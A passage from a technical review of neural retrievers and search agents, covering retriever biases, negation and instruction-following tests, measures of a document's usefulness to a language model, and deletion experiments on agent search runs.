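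Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether several of these features together could outweigh the presence of the answer. For the question of who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name and added that it "received mixed reviews upon its release". The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, between two copies of the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria. Dragon+ scored the document with the answer higher in 1.2% of such pairs. The best of eight retrievers, ReasonIR-8B, which its developers trained for questions that need reasoning, did so in 8.0%.

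MS MARCO's editors marked passages they could write an answer from, and the first document contains no answer. Preferring the first document isn't obviously wrong by the standard of topical relevance, since it is all about the game and the second is mostly about a town. The retrievers trained on the editors' labels had learned topical relevance much better than the editors' criterion.

Contriever was pretrained without relevance labels, using pieces of text from the same document as positives. It chose the document with the answer in 0.4% of pairs after pretraining, and in 0.8% after training on MS MARCO's labels. Training on the labels therefore didn't cause the weakness, but it did little to reduce it. It may also strengthen one part of the weakness, the preference for early text. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Coelho and colleagues in which this preference appeared during contrastive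 pretraining and grew with training on MS MARCO.

The preference for short documents may come from the architecture, because a single vector has to summarize the whole document and unrelated sentences dilute the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it separately. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every word, still chose the right document in only 7.6% of pairs, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

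The idea for these tests came from 60 failed searches, so such errors also happen outside constructed pairs. The tests don't show how often they happen, and few real documents put an answer between two copies of the same irrelevant text.

### Text written by language models

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported that retrievers rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, a preference it called source bias. The usual test is to put each human passage and a language model's rewrite of it in one collection and check which ranks higher.

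Huang and colleagues ran this test on 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the rewrites in all 70 combinations, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight, which were either general-purpose embedding models or trained without relevance labels, showed no consistent preference. Lengthening the rewrites didn't reverse the preference, so the preference for short documents doesn't fully explain it.

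Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested Contriever after different kinds of training. These are the shares of Google queries from Natural Questions for which each version of the right passage came first:

| Training after pretraining | Human original first | Machine rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
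| Natural Questions, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Natural Questions, rewritten passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

All four versions have the same architecture and pretraining, so neither can be the reason the preference changed direction. The last two rows differ only in who wrote the passages. This is the clearest evidence that training data can determine which source a retriever favours.

The last row doesn't obviously follow from the contrastive loss formula, though. If the negatives were rewrites too, style couldn't distinguish them from the positives, and the best score wouldn't depend on it. Perhaps a retriever does better with the kind of text it trained on, or with passages it has already seen. Training on human text doesn't guarantee a preference for it either. After training on human-written passages from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, Contriever ranked the rewrite first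 for 30.7% of claims and the original first for 26.0%.

Xion and Nejdl also retrained three other retrievers on MS MARCO, but the retraining damaged them, so the results are weak evidence. One retriever ranked the human original first for 21.7% of SciFact's claims before retraining and for 3.0% afterwards. Huang and colleagues' results from retraining three encoders are more informative. In 34 of 42 combinations of encoder and collection, training on MS MARCO shifted the encoder's preference towards machine text. In the other eight, the encoder already favoured machine text, and training reduced that preference. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference.

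Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, blame pretraining instead. Most retrievers start out as language models that learned to predict missing words. Wang and colleagues argue that training for prediction and training for retrieval push a model's weights in similar directions, so retrievers come to favour text because it is predictable. To test this, they had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the wording is. The retriever ANCE scored more predictable rewrites higher, with a correlation between score and unpredictability below −0.8 in all three collections.

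However, those correlations are between averages for each temperature, which can hide a lot of variation between passages. Xion and Nejdl compared individual pairs and used the retriever's own network to measure how predictable each passage was. The more predictable passage got the higher score about half the time or less, and 46.1% of the time on SciFact for the Contriever trained on MS MARCO. This is evidence against predictability being the main cause, unless training for retrieval made the network a poor measure of predictability.

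Keyword retrievers tend to prefer machine-written documents when a language model has rephrased the query, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). In an agent, a language model always writes the sub-queries.

### Negation and exclusion

Each example in the NevIR test has two passages that differ only in a negation, and two queries that each fit one of the passages. A model passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. A model that ignores negation does worse than guessing because it ranks the same passage first both times.

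Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test on 1,380 pairs and added newer models:

| Model | Type | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MS MARCO (110 million parameters) | Embedding retriever | 6.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embedding retriever | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Embedding retriever | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-small (61 million parameters) | Reranker | 27.7% |
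| MonoT5-3B | Reranker | 50.6% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model that reorders a list | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | The same, with reasoning | 77.3% |

Architecture clearly matters. The reranker MonoT5-small and the BERT retriever were both trained on MS MARCO, but MonoT5-small did four times as well with about half the parameters, presumably because it reads the query and the passage together. Training data probably matters too. GritLM and one version of Promptriever, a retriever trained to follow instructions, both start from the language model Mistral-7B, but GritLM scored 39.0% and Promptriever 19.7%. GritLM was also trained to generate text, so the data may not be the only reason for the gap.

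MS MARCO contains very little negation, so a retriever trained on it has few chances to learn to handle negation. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on NevIR's pairs, one embedding retriever's score rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, and the reranker MonoT5-base's from 34.9% to 71.3%. Of the four kinds of model they trained, only the reranker's gains transferred to ExcluIR, a test with queries such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands.

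The training also made the embedding retriever worse on MS MARCO. The version that did best on negation had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.06 there, on a measure that gives 1 when the right passage comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on. A version chosen to balance the two tests scored 0.20 on MS MARCO and lost only about a point on NevIR, the negation test.

### Instructions about what counts as relevant

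Users and agents can also state what they would count as relevant. *FollowIR* (2024) tested whether retrievers follow such statements, using the detailed descriptions of relevance that come with TREC topics. It changes a description so that some relevant documents no longer qualify, then checks whether those documents move down the ranking. The score is 0 if they don't move, negative if they move up, and 100 at best. *When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) lists scores of 12.8 for Promptriever, 10.3 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model and 0.7 for GritLM.

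Developers can make training labels reflect such instructions. In *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval* (2026), each query has 30 hard negatives, including one to three that the instruction rules out. This makes the labels vary with the instruction, which is necessary for a retriever to learn to use it.

Wu and Zhang's own test, SwitchIR, shows which instructions retrievers can follow. Each item has one query, two documents and opposite instructions. These are the shares of items for which seven retrievers, on average, got every version of both instructions right:

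| What the instruction changes | Example | Template texts | More natural texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute | For teen users, or for adult users | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| What to include and exclude | Prices but no safety warnings, or the reverse | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| The direction of a relation | A causes B, or B causes A | 1.5% | 8.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first row and about 6% on the others. The retrievers do best when the instruction names a different attribute. They also do far better than guessing when the instruction swaps what to include and exclude, even though the two instructions then use the same words. But when the instruction reverses a relation, they barely beat guessing on the more natural texts and do worse than guessing on the template texts.

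Wu and Zhang also derive exactly when a reversal succeeds. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the query vectors under the two instructions, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the vectors of the documents that should win. Define

$$b=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)\cdot(y_1-y_2),\qquad r=\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)\cdot(y_1-y_2)$$

The right document's lead is then $r+b$ under the first instruction and $r-b$ under the second. Here $b$ is the retriever's preference for the first document regardless of the instruction, and $r$ is how far the instruction shifts the scores in the right direction. Both leads are positive only if $r>|b|$. If $b$ is 0.03 and $r$ is 0.02, for example, the leads are 0.05 and −0.01, so the first document scores higher under both instructions.

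In the more natural texts, the scores of the four retrievers analysed most often shifted the right way but not far enough (46% to 59% of cases). In the template texts, this happened in only 29% to 37% of cases, and the scores shifted the wrong way or not at all at least as often.

More training can fix much of this without a change of architecture. Wu and Zhang trained Qwen3 embedding models on five kinds of relation and tested them on a sixth. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0% to 92.5% on template texts and from 9.9% to 70.1% on more natural ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached only 35.7% and 13.5%, so model size also matters. Without this training, the retrievers scored well below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker, which reached 29.2% and 47.0%. Given the NevIR results, developers should check that such training doesn't harm ordinary searches.

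InfoSearch tests rerankers and retrievers on 600 basic queries with conditions such as a document's intended audience, source or length. Its main score, WISE, rises when documents that meet the condition move up the ranking and is negative when the ranking moves the wrong way. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) reports scores of 33.5 for GPT-4o and 14.5 for the best open reranker in earlier tests, and 50.9 for the paper's own reranker. On audience, the condition closest to cognitive relevance, GPT-4o scored 7.4 and the paper's reranker scored 52.1.

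Their method asks a small language model one question about the topic and one about each condition, then multiplies the probabilities. Suppose the daughter in the anticoagulant search wants something for non-experts. If the dosing table has a 0.9 chance of being on topic and a 0.1 chance of suiting that audience, it scores 0.09. A leaflet with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72, so it ranks higher.

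This method needs no new training. With the same language model, asking one combined question scored 32.9 and asking separate questions scored 47.6, so some of the apparent lack of ability comes from how the question is asked. But Ahmed and Al Musaddiq wrote their questions with InfoSearch's conditions in mind, so the method may do less well on other conditions. GPT-4o also beat it on a stricter measure, 32.1 to 19.2, which the two researchers attribute to how that measure compares raw scores.

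### Beyond the pair

A model can order two passages correctly and still rank them 100th and 101st. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested NevIR's passages among other search results. They started from a weighted combination of three retrievers, then trained a new ranker on the pairs alone. The new ranker placed the right passage above the other for 56.6% of 2,736 queries, compared with 52.3% for the combination. But the right passage's average rank worsened from 4 to 92, which a test of the pairs alone would have missed.

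Reranking the top 20 results improved both measures. With the language model Qwen3-14B as the reranker, and the original scores used to break ties, the right passage ranked above its twin for 77.5% of queries. It ranked first in the whole list for 59.2%, up from 33.6%.

Bian and colleagues also had people review the official labels for 76 queries. The reviewers called 19 a tie and left four unresolved. In the 52 cases where they preferred one passage and could compare it with the official choice, they disagreed with that choice five times. Some labels therefore depend on who reads the passages, even in a test built around a single word.

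How often searches depend on a negation, a direction or a passage's style also affects how much these errors matter. Pair tests measure the error rate but not this frequency. If one search in 100 depends on a negation and the retriever gets 60% of those wrong, negation causes errors in 0.6% of all searches. If one search in five does, the figure is 12%.

An agent may not need the two passages in the right order, because it can read both. The original combination of retrievers put both in the top ten for 93% of Bian and colleagues' queries, though it ranked the right one higher only about half the time.

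## Experiments on whether relevant documents are the ones an agent needs

When a language model reads the search results, a document's relevance to a person may matter less than whether the model can use it. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that retrieval should aim at model utility, which is how much a document improves the model's output. Model utility is also easier to measure than utility to the user, because a developer can give the model a question with a known answer, with and without the document, and compare the results. Users of these systems judge the final answer instead of a list of documents, so on this view a document is useful if it improves that answer.

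Three of the four researchers, with other co-authors, turned the idea into a formula. For a question $q$, a document $d$ and a language model $L$, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define utility as

$$u(d;L,q)=\mathrm{Acc}(L(q,d))-\mathrm{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing))$$

Here $L(q,d)$ is the model's answer after reading the document and $L(q,\varnothing)$ is its answer without one. Accuracy is 1 if the answer contains the known right answer and 0 if not. A document therefore scores 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

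Utility in this sense depends on the model, since another model might answer correctly without the document or misinterpret it. Other researchers look for documents that would help any model, a property *Beyond Relevance* calls LLM-agnostic utility.

The formula also tests each document alone, which causes trouble when a question needs two. If neither document is enough to answer the question, both score 0, even if the model would answer correctly after reading the pair. The alternative is to measure utility in context, given the set $S$ of other documents that the model has read:

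$$u(d\mid S;L,q)=\mathrm{Acc}(L(q,S\cup\{d\}))-\mathrm{Acc}(L(q,S))$$

The second document of the pair now scores 1 if the first is in $S$. An agent is nearly always in this position. It can also use a document to write its next sub-query, which neither formula accounts for.

### Scoring documents by the answers they produce

Salemi (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, working with Hamed Zamani, tested a simple version of model utility called eRAG. A language model reads each retrieved document alone with the question, and the quality of its answer becomes the document's label. The two researchers then checked how well the share of good documents among 50 results predicted the quality of the model's answer after it had read all 50. These are the correlations (Kendall's tau) across questions, with BM25 as the retriever:

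| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage contains the answer | 0.353 | 0.396 | |
| Human annotators | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.043 |
| An LLM judge (Mistral 7B) | 0.028 | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| eRAG | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.329 |

Salemi and Zamani conclude that the best relevance labels for the documents a model reads come from the model itself. The comparison favours eRAG, though, because the same model produces both the labels and the final answers. If it can answer a question from memory, every document gets a good label and the final answer is right, even if no document helped. The human labels also applied to whole Wikipedia articles, so the comparison counted every 100-word passage of a relevant article as relevant. And the model, T5-small, has only 60 million parameters.

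Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave a model the same question with ten different sets of five passages. A good measure should give the highest scores to the sets that led to right answers. For the six models tested on Natural Questions, eRAG's rank correlations with the correct order were between 0.31 and 0.41, compared with 0.46 to 0.56 for nDCG with ordinary relevance labels. On another collection, PopQA, eRAG's correlations were zero or negative for most models. Some of eRAG's earlier success may therefore have come from telling easy questions from hard ones. But this test favours relevance labels, because an answer counted as right only if the set contained a relevant passage.

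Trappolini and colleagues propose a different measure, which takes account of the harm that irrelevant passages do. They gave each model one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were strongly distracting than when they were weakly distracting, although nDCG gives both lists the same score. To measure distraction, they told the model to decline if a passage didn't contain the answer, then calculated how likely it was to answer anyway. The utility of a passage $p$ is

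$$u(q,p)=R(q,p)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{no answer}\mid q,p)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one. The score for a list of $k$ passages, called UDCG, is

$$\mathrm{UDCG}=\sigma\Bigl(\frac1k\sum_{u_i>0}u_i+\frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{u_i<0}u_i\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$, usually a third, sets how much distraction counts. Suppose the relevant passage has a utility of 0.9. If the model would answer from each of the four irrelevant passages 10% of the time, the list scores $\sigma(0.18-0.027)=0.54$. If it would answer from each of them 90% of the time, the list scores $\sigma(0.18-0.24)=0.49$.

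A version with learned weights for each list position correlated with answer quality 36% better than nDCG on average, and the simple version did about as well. Trappolini and colleagues also used each kind of label to choose the best five of 25 passages, as a perfect reranker would. Choosing by their utility scores instead of relevance labels alone raised the share of right answers by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. But it cut wrong answers roughly in half, for example from 9.4% to 4.8% for Qwen 7B, because the models declined to answer more often.

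The gain came mostly from avoiding harmful passages. The measure still depends on $R$, an ordinary relevance label, to identify the passages worth having. In most of these tests, an LLM judge that had seen the right answer assigned that label.

### Whether one model's useful passages help another

In the study of LLM-specific utility, Zhang and colleagues used their formula to find the passages that were useful to each of four models, then had the models answer questions with different sets of passages. The results on Natural Questions for two of the models were:

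| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Top 20 from a retriever | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Passages that people labelled relevant | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Passages useful to that model | 80.3% | 82.2% |

On this collection and MS MARCO, only about half of the passages that people labelled relevant were useful to a given model. Still, a model generally did better with the passages people labelled relevant than with those useful to a different model.

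Each model was almost certain to do best with its own passages, because Zhang and colleagues had selected them by checking which ones led that model to the right answer. The poor results with another model's passages could reflect differences in which questions the models can answer unaided, rather than in which passages help them. If Qwen can answer a question without help, no passage counts as useful to it, so Llama may get no passages for a question it can't answer alone. There was some sign that the models also use passages differently, since the human-labelled passages that helped a model tended to be more predictable to it than those that didn't.

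A retriever or reranker has to pick useful passages without knowing the answer. Language models did this poorly when Zhang and colleagues asked them to select the passages useful to themselves. The best methods scored 50 to 54 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The models also answered best with passages that a stronger model had selected, which suggests either that usefulness doesn't depend mainly on the individual model or that models can't recognize which passages are useful to them.

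### Deleting one document and replaying the search

Unlike the experiments above, *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that could search again after reading. The agent used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. For each sub-query, BM25 fetched 50 paragraphs, a reranker reordered them, and the agent read those in the top ten that it hadn't seen.

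The agent answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which need facts from two articles. One was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search found a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention her party. A model that reads only this passage can't answer the question. But the agent put Lingle's name into its next sub-query, which found a passage with her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a document like the first passage bridge evidence.

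To find out how common such documents are, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. They compared each replay with the original in three ways:

- $\Delta_a$, how much worse the final answer became, measured by F1, the overlap in words with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1
- $\Delta_q$, how much worse the results of the next sub-query became, measured by nDCG
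- $\Delta_e$, how many more turns the agent needed

They put the three on the same scale, using the range of values observed for each, and added them up:

$$\mathrm{CTU}=\frac{\Delta_a+1}{2}+\frac{\Delta_q+1}{2}+\frac{\Delta_e+2}{5}$$

CTU stands for counterfactual trajectory utility. A document whose deletion changes nothing scores $0.5+0.5+0.4=1.4$, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treated any document above 1.4 as one the agent needed. They also measured each document's static usefulness, which is how much it improved a model's answer to the original question when the model read nothing else. After leaving out runs with a single turn, they had 23,322 observations:

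| | Deletion hurt the run | Deletion didn't hurt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Useful when read alone | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Not useful when read alone | 35.7% | 61.0% |

Static usefulness had a rank correlation of −0.026 with CTU, so it explained less than 0.1% of the variation in CTU. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the labels researchers use to train and test retrievers are wrong for agents. If they are right, that would be a reason to retrain retrievers on agents' own behaviour.

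### How much the replays establish

The 35.7% is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3% of the documents were useful when read alone, while deletion hurt the run for 36.85% of them. If the two measures had nothing to do with each other, the share of documents in the bridge group would be

$$(1-0.033)\times0.3685=35.6\%$$

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also do this calculation and warn against treating the percentage as a separate finding. They put more weight on a second comparison, which replaces static usefulness with high scores from both BM25 and the reranker. Of the 9,600 documents on which BM25 and the reranker agreed, 27.1% scored high, and 27.2% scored low but hurt the run when deleted. The 27.2% is also close to what would be expected if scores were independent of the effect of deletion. Deletion hurt the run for 37.1% of these documents, and $(1-0.271)\times0.371$ is 27.0%. The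 case therefore depends on the lack of correlation.

There would also be no correlation if CTU were mostly noise. Language models can give slightly different outputs for the same input even on settings meant to prevent it, and a small change in one sub-query can send the rest of a run in another direction. The way to measure this is to replay runs with nothing deleted, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no such test. They argue that noise shouldn't affect the overall conclusions, given tens of thousands of observations. That is true of an average but not of a correlation, which noise pulls towards zero however much data there is. The usual approximation is

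$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of the variation in the two measures that are not noise. If only 5% of the variation in each were real, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.025.

The average results suggest that noise could be a serious problem. The mean CTU was 1.391, just below the value that indicates no effect. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer and the next search, though it added 0.13 turns. If the agent really needed a third of its documents, enough of the others must have been harmful to offset them. That is possible, given the work on distracting passages, but random variation would also produce an average close to no effect.

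Deletion also shortens what the agent reads and moves the remaining documents up, which might change its next sub-query whatever the deleted document contained. *IG-Search* (2026) trained search agents with a reward based on a similar comparison. Agents scored 0.430 on average when the comparison replaced the retrieved documents with random ones, but 0.403 when it used no documents. That experiment removed all the documents rather than one in ten, so any bias from a single deletion is probably smaller. Still, swapping each document for an unrelated one would have been a better test of its content.

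The threshold is also easy to meet. If a replay reaches the same answer but takes one more turn, CTU is 1.6, and the document counts as one the agent needed. Even if the answer also improved by 0.3, CTU would be 1.45 and the document would still count. The paper's definition requires bridge evidence to introduce a name or relation that appears for the first time in the next sub-query, but the 35.7% includes documents that nobody checked for this.

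In other cases, the test may miss documents that matter. If two passages name Lingle, deleting either one alone changes nothing, though the agent needs one of them. The Hawaii question may be an example, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also describe the agent reading at its first step that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. That would have given it both the name and the party.

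A second experiment measured how often the agent reused names from the documents in its next sub-query. It compared names that were typical of the supporting articles in HotpotQA's labels with names that appeared only in other documents. The agent reused 6.1% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, across 227,139 observations. This supports the relevance labels, since the names the agent reused came mostly from documents that the labels mark as relevant. However, names that were already in the question may explain some of the gap, because the count doesn't exclude them.

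Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found no consistent link between bridge documents and the names that appear in the next sub-query. In a pilot with 300 questions, typical names from bridge documents appeared in the next sub-query slightly more often than those from documents that were also useful alone. In the full experiment they appeared less often, 5.1% against 6.2%, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. When they counted all names, those in bridge documents appeared less often than those in documents classed as useless.

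Bridge documents certainly exist, as the Hawaii question shows, but this experiment can't say how common they are, even for this one small agent.

### BrowseComp-Plus and retrievers that find more labelled evidence

If human labels were unrelated to what agents need, a retriever that did better by those labels wouldn't make agents more accurate. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the test collection with 830 very hard questions, allows a direct check. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the labelled evidence each retriever put in its top five when given the whole question, then had agents use the retrievers. These are the results for the two agents that they tested with all five:

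| Retriever | Labelled evidence found | Accuracy of SearchR1-32B | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 3.86% | 3.49% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 6.2% | 5.66% | 4.10% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 4B | 9.8% | 9.40% | 7.83% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2% | 9.43% | 9.16% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 14.5% | 10.36% | 10.36% |

The order is the same in every column. These agents made fewer than two searches per question, so they had little chance to make up for a poor retriever. Agents that searched much more also gained from the largest Qwen3 model. OpenAI's o3, which made about 25 searches per question, scored 49.3% with BM25 and 63.5% with that model.

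Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled evidence without a search, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it ran its own searches, it answered 14.6% correctly using BM25 and 35.4% using the largest Qwen3 model. The labelled documents are therefore nearly always sufficient, partly because the students who checked the labels dropped questions if the documents didn't support an answer.

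The collection is also artificial, since Chen and colleagues filled it with pages that came up in searches for parts of the questions. When they added more than nine million other web pages, the embedding retriever still beat BM25 with both agents they tested, but by a smaller margin. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a newer version with 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the questions.

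The ranking of retrievers changes with the query. BM25 performs very poorly when given a whole question of over 100 words, but agents write short sub-queries with keywords and quotation marks, which helps explain why it did best in Meng and colleagues' tests on short passages. Two much smaller neural retrievers, SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2, also handled such sub-queries better than embedding models with seven or eight billion parameters. On its short-answer questions, *SAGE* (2026) found that SearchR1-32B did markedly better with BM25 than with the embedding retrievers, although the same agent did worst with BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus. A retriever's score on labelled evidence may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work for an agent, unless the test uses the kind of query that the agent writes.

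Meng and colleagues' results for rerankers are the best evidence that training on human labels can make a reranker useful to agents. All three rerankers were trained on MS MARCO's labels, yet reranking consistently improved the agents' accuracy and reduced the number of searches. It helped more when the reranker had more candidates to choose from. The reranker that wrote out its reasoning had no clear advantage, because it often misinterpreted the purpose of keyword queries.

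### Whether the retriever or the query is at fault

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), Liu, Zhu and two colleagues kept the retriever fixed and changed the agent. Six agents answered the BrowseComp-Plus questions using the largest Qwen3 embedding model, which returned five results per search. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Across the six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of labelled evidence found, but at only 0.16 with the amount of text the agents took in.

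Six agents is a small sample, and a stronger model might be better at both searching and answering, so Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents had retrieved a document that people had labelled as containing the answer and others hadn't. The agents that had were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that hadn't. For these questions, at least, agents almost always needed such a document to answer correctly.

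A wrong answer counts as a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a document with the answer, and as a utilization gap if it did. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five agents and 48% for the sixth. In most retrieval gaps, the agent hadn't found any labelled evidence, so it had been searching in the wrong place from the beginning. In a smaller test on the open web, with four agents and an LLM judge in place of human labels, retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of errors.

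Liu and Zhu attribute the retrieval gaps to the agents' queries. All six agents used the same retriever but found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the answer documents, and Liu and Zhu argue that only the queries can explain this 27-point difference. That is a sound explanation of why the agents differ, but it doesn't show that the queries caused the gaps, because Liu and Zhu never tried another retriever. A better one might have found the evidence with the same sub-queries. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with the largest Qwen3 model, although BM25's poor settings account for some of that 17-point difference.

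It is also unclear what makes a query good. A model that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, so some of its skill at writing queries may come from what it already knows. The weaker agents' later searches rarely helped. Between 78% and 94% of all searches, depending on the agent, added no new evidence.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire new research, has a similar result. About half of the papers that an agent should have found didn't appear in any of its searches. The first search, which used the request as written, returned about two-thirds of the right papers that the agent saw. Later searches narrowed to a subtopic and added few more.

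### Relevant to which query?

A labeller who worked through the Hawaii question would have marked the passage about Lingle as relevant. HotpotQA's labels cover both steps of a question, and BrowseComp-Plus's cover every clue. Static usefulness, which is how useful a document is to a model when judged on its own, failed to predict the agent's needs in *Bridge Evidence*. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had HotpotQA's labels, but they didn't report whether deleting a labelled document did more harm than deleting an unlabelled one.

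Static usefulness was also measured against the original question, while a retriever ranks documents for a sub-query. If the sub-query is "6th governor of Hawaii", the passage that names Lingle answers it directly. Ordinary relevance can therefore be enough to find a passage that links the question to its answer, provided that the sub-query asks for that step. The comparison with BM25 and reranker scores should have detected some of this effect. It found no correlation either, but noise in the replays could have hidden one.

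Liu and Zhu provide better evidence that some documents matter mainly for the search. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of questions correctly when given all the labelled evidence for each question, and 87.4% when given only the documents that contained the answer. The other evidence documents, which supported the intermediate clues, added almost nothing when the model already had the answer documents. But an agent that starts with only the question may need them to find the answer documents. Scoring documents only by their effect on the final answer would teach a retriever to neglect them.

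Labels may also predict which retriever is better without predicting the effect of each deletion. If three passages name the governor, an agent can lose any one of them without harm, but it can't proceed if the retriever misses all three.

### Correct answers and the people who want them

All these measures of model utility depend on a right answer that somebody wrote down in advance. For a person $p$ with a task of their own, the definition would have to be

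$$u_p(d;L,q)=V_p(L(q,d))-V_p(L(q,\varnothing))$$

where $V_p$ is how much an answer is worth to that person. The experiments replace $V_p$ with accuracy, which is the same for everyone, so the situation that makes a document situationally relevant drops out.

In the anticoagulant search, the general guideline would be enough for a model to answer the sub-query correctly, because the sub-query didn't mention the kidneys. The dosing table would then have a utility of zero, because it couldn't improve an answer that was already correct. A document that confirms what the model already remembers also scores zero, even if the daughter wants something she can show the cardiologist. In their study of LLM-specific utility, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that documents can also serve as sources and support trust, but they leave those uses for later work.

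The value of declining to answer also depends on the person. Someone checking a drug dose might accept many more refusals to avoid one wrong answer than someone settling a pub quiz, who might prefer a guess. But Trappolini and colleagues tuned $\gamma$, the weight on distraction, to predict how well models answer.

Supporters of model utility can reply that users want correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Relevance* that users assess the final answer, so a retriever that improves it serves them even if they would have chosen different documents. That is right for many questions, such as which party Lingle belongs to, because the answer is the same whoever asks. The question can also include the person's situation. If the agent includes the mother's kidney disease in the question, the correct answer changes, and the dosing table becomes useful to the model for the same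 reason it is useful to the daughter.

But this works only if somebody knows the correct answer to the fuller question. The study of LLM-specific utility used factual questions because other kinds are very difficult to evaluate, and BrowseComp's questions have short answers that are easy to check. Cardiologists could supply a correct dose for the mother, but they couldn't say how she weighs the risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke, so a retriever trained on model utility would have no labels for the documents that might help her decide.

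## Retrievers trained on an agent's behaviour and results

An agent's run leaves a record of which search results the agent opened, what it wrote about them, what it searched for next and whether its answer was right. Developers can turn this record into relevance labels without hiring annotators. Four methods from 2026, Agentic-R, LRAT, AgentIR and ITER, use such records to train embedding retrievers. They differ in who or what determines which documents were relevant.

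### One search, labelled four ways

Liu and colleagues, who developed Agentic-R, show two runs of an agent on a question from HotpotQA: who founded the honky-tonk (a country-music bar) at the centre of John Travolta's third major acting role? In both runs, the agent first searched for "John Travolta third major acting role". In one, the embedding model E5 returned a biography that lists many of Travolta's films, and the agent guessed that the film was *Get Shorty* and named the wrong founder. In the other, Agentic-R returned the page on *Urban Cowboy*, which describes the film as Travolta's third major role and names the bar, Gilley's Club. The agent then found the founder, Mickey Gilley, with one more search.

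To label a search like this one, Agentic-R fetches 20 passages and tries each separately. The agent reads the passage, continues from that point and gives a final answer. The passage passes if that answer exactly matches the benchmark's. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, also scores each passage from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the sub-query. Where possible, the model is given the correct answer to the sub-query as a hint, which it has inferred from the whole run and the benchmark's answer. Agentic-R then sorts the passages by whether they passed and, within each group, by score. The top passage becomes the positive if it passed and scored at least 60, and 15 passages from further down become negatives. The ranking therefore depends first on the benchmark's answers, and then on Qwen2.5-72B's scores to order the many passages that tie.

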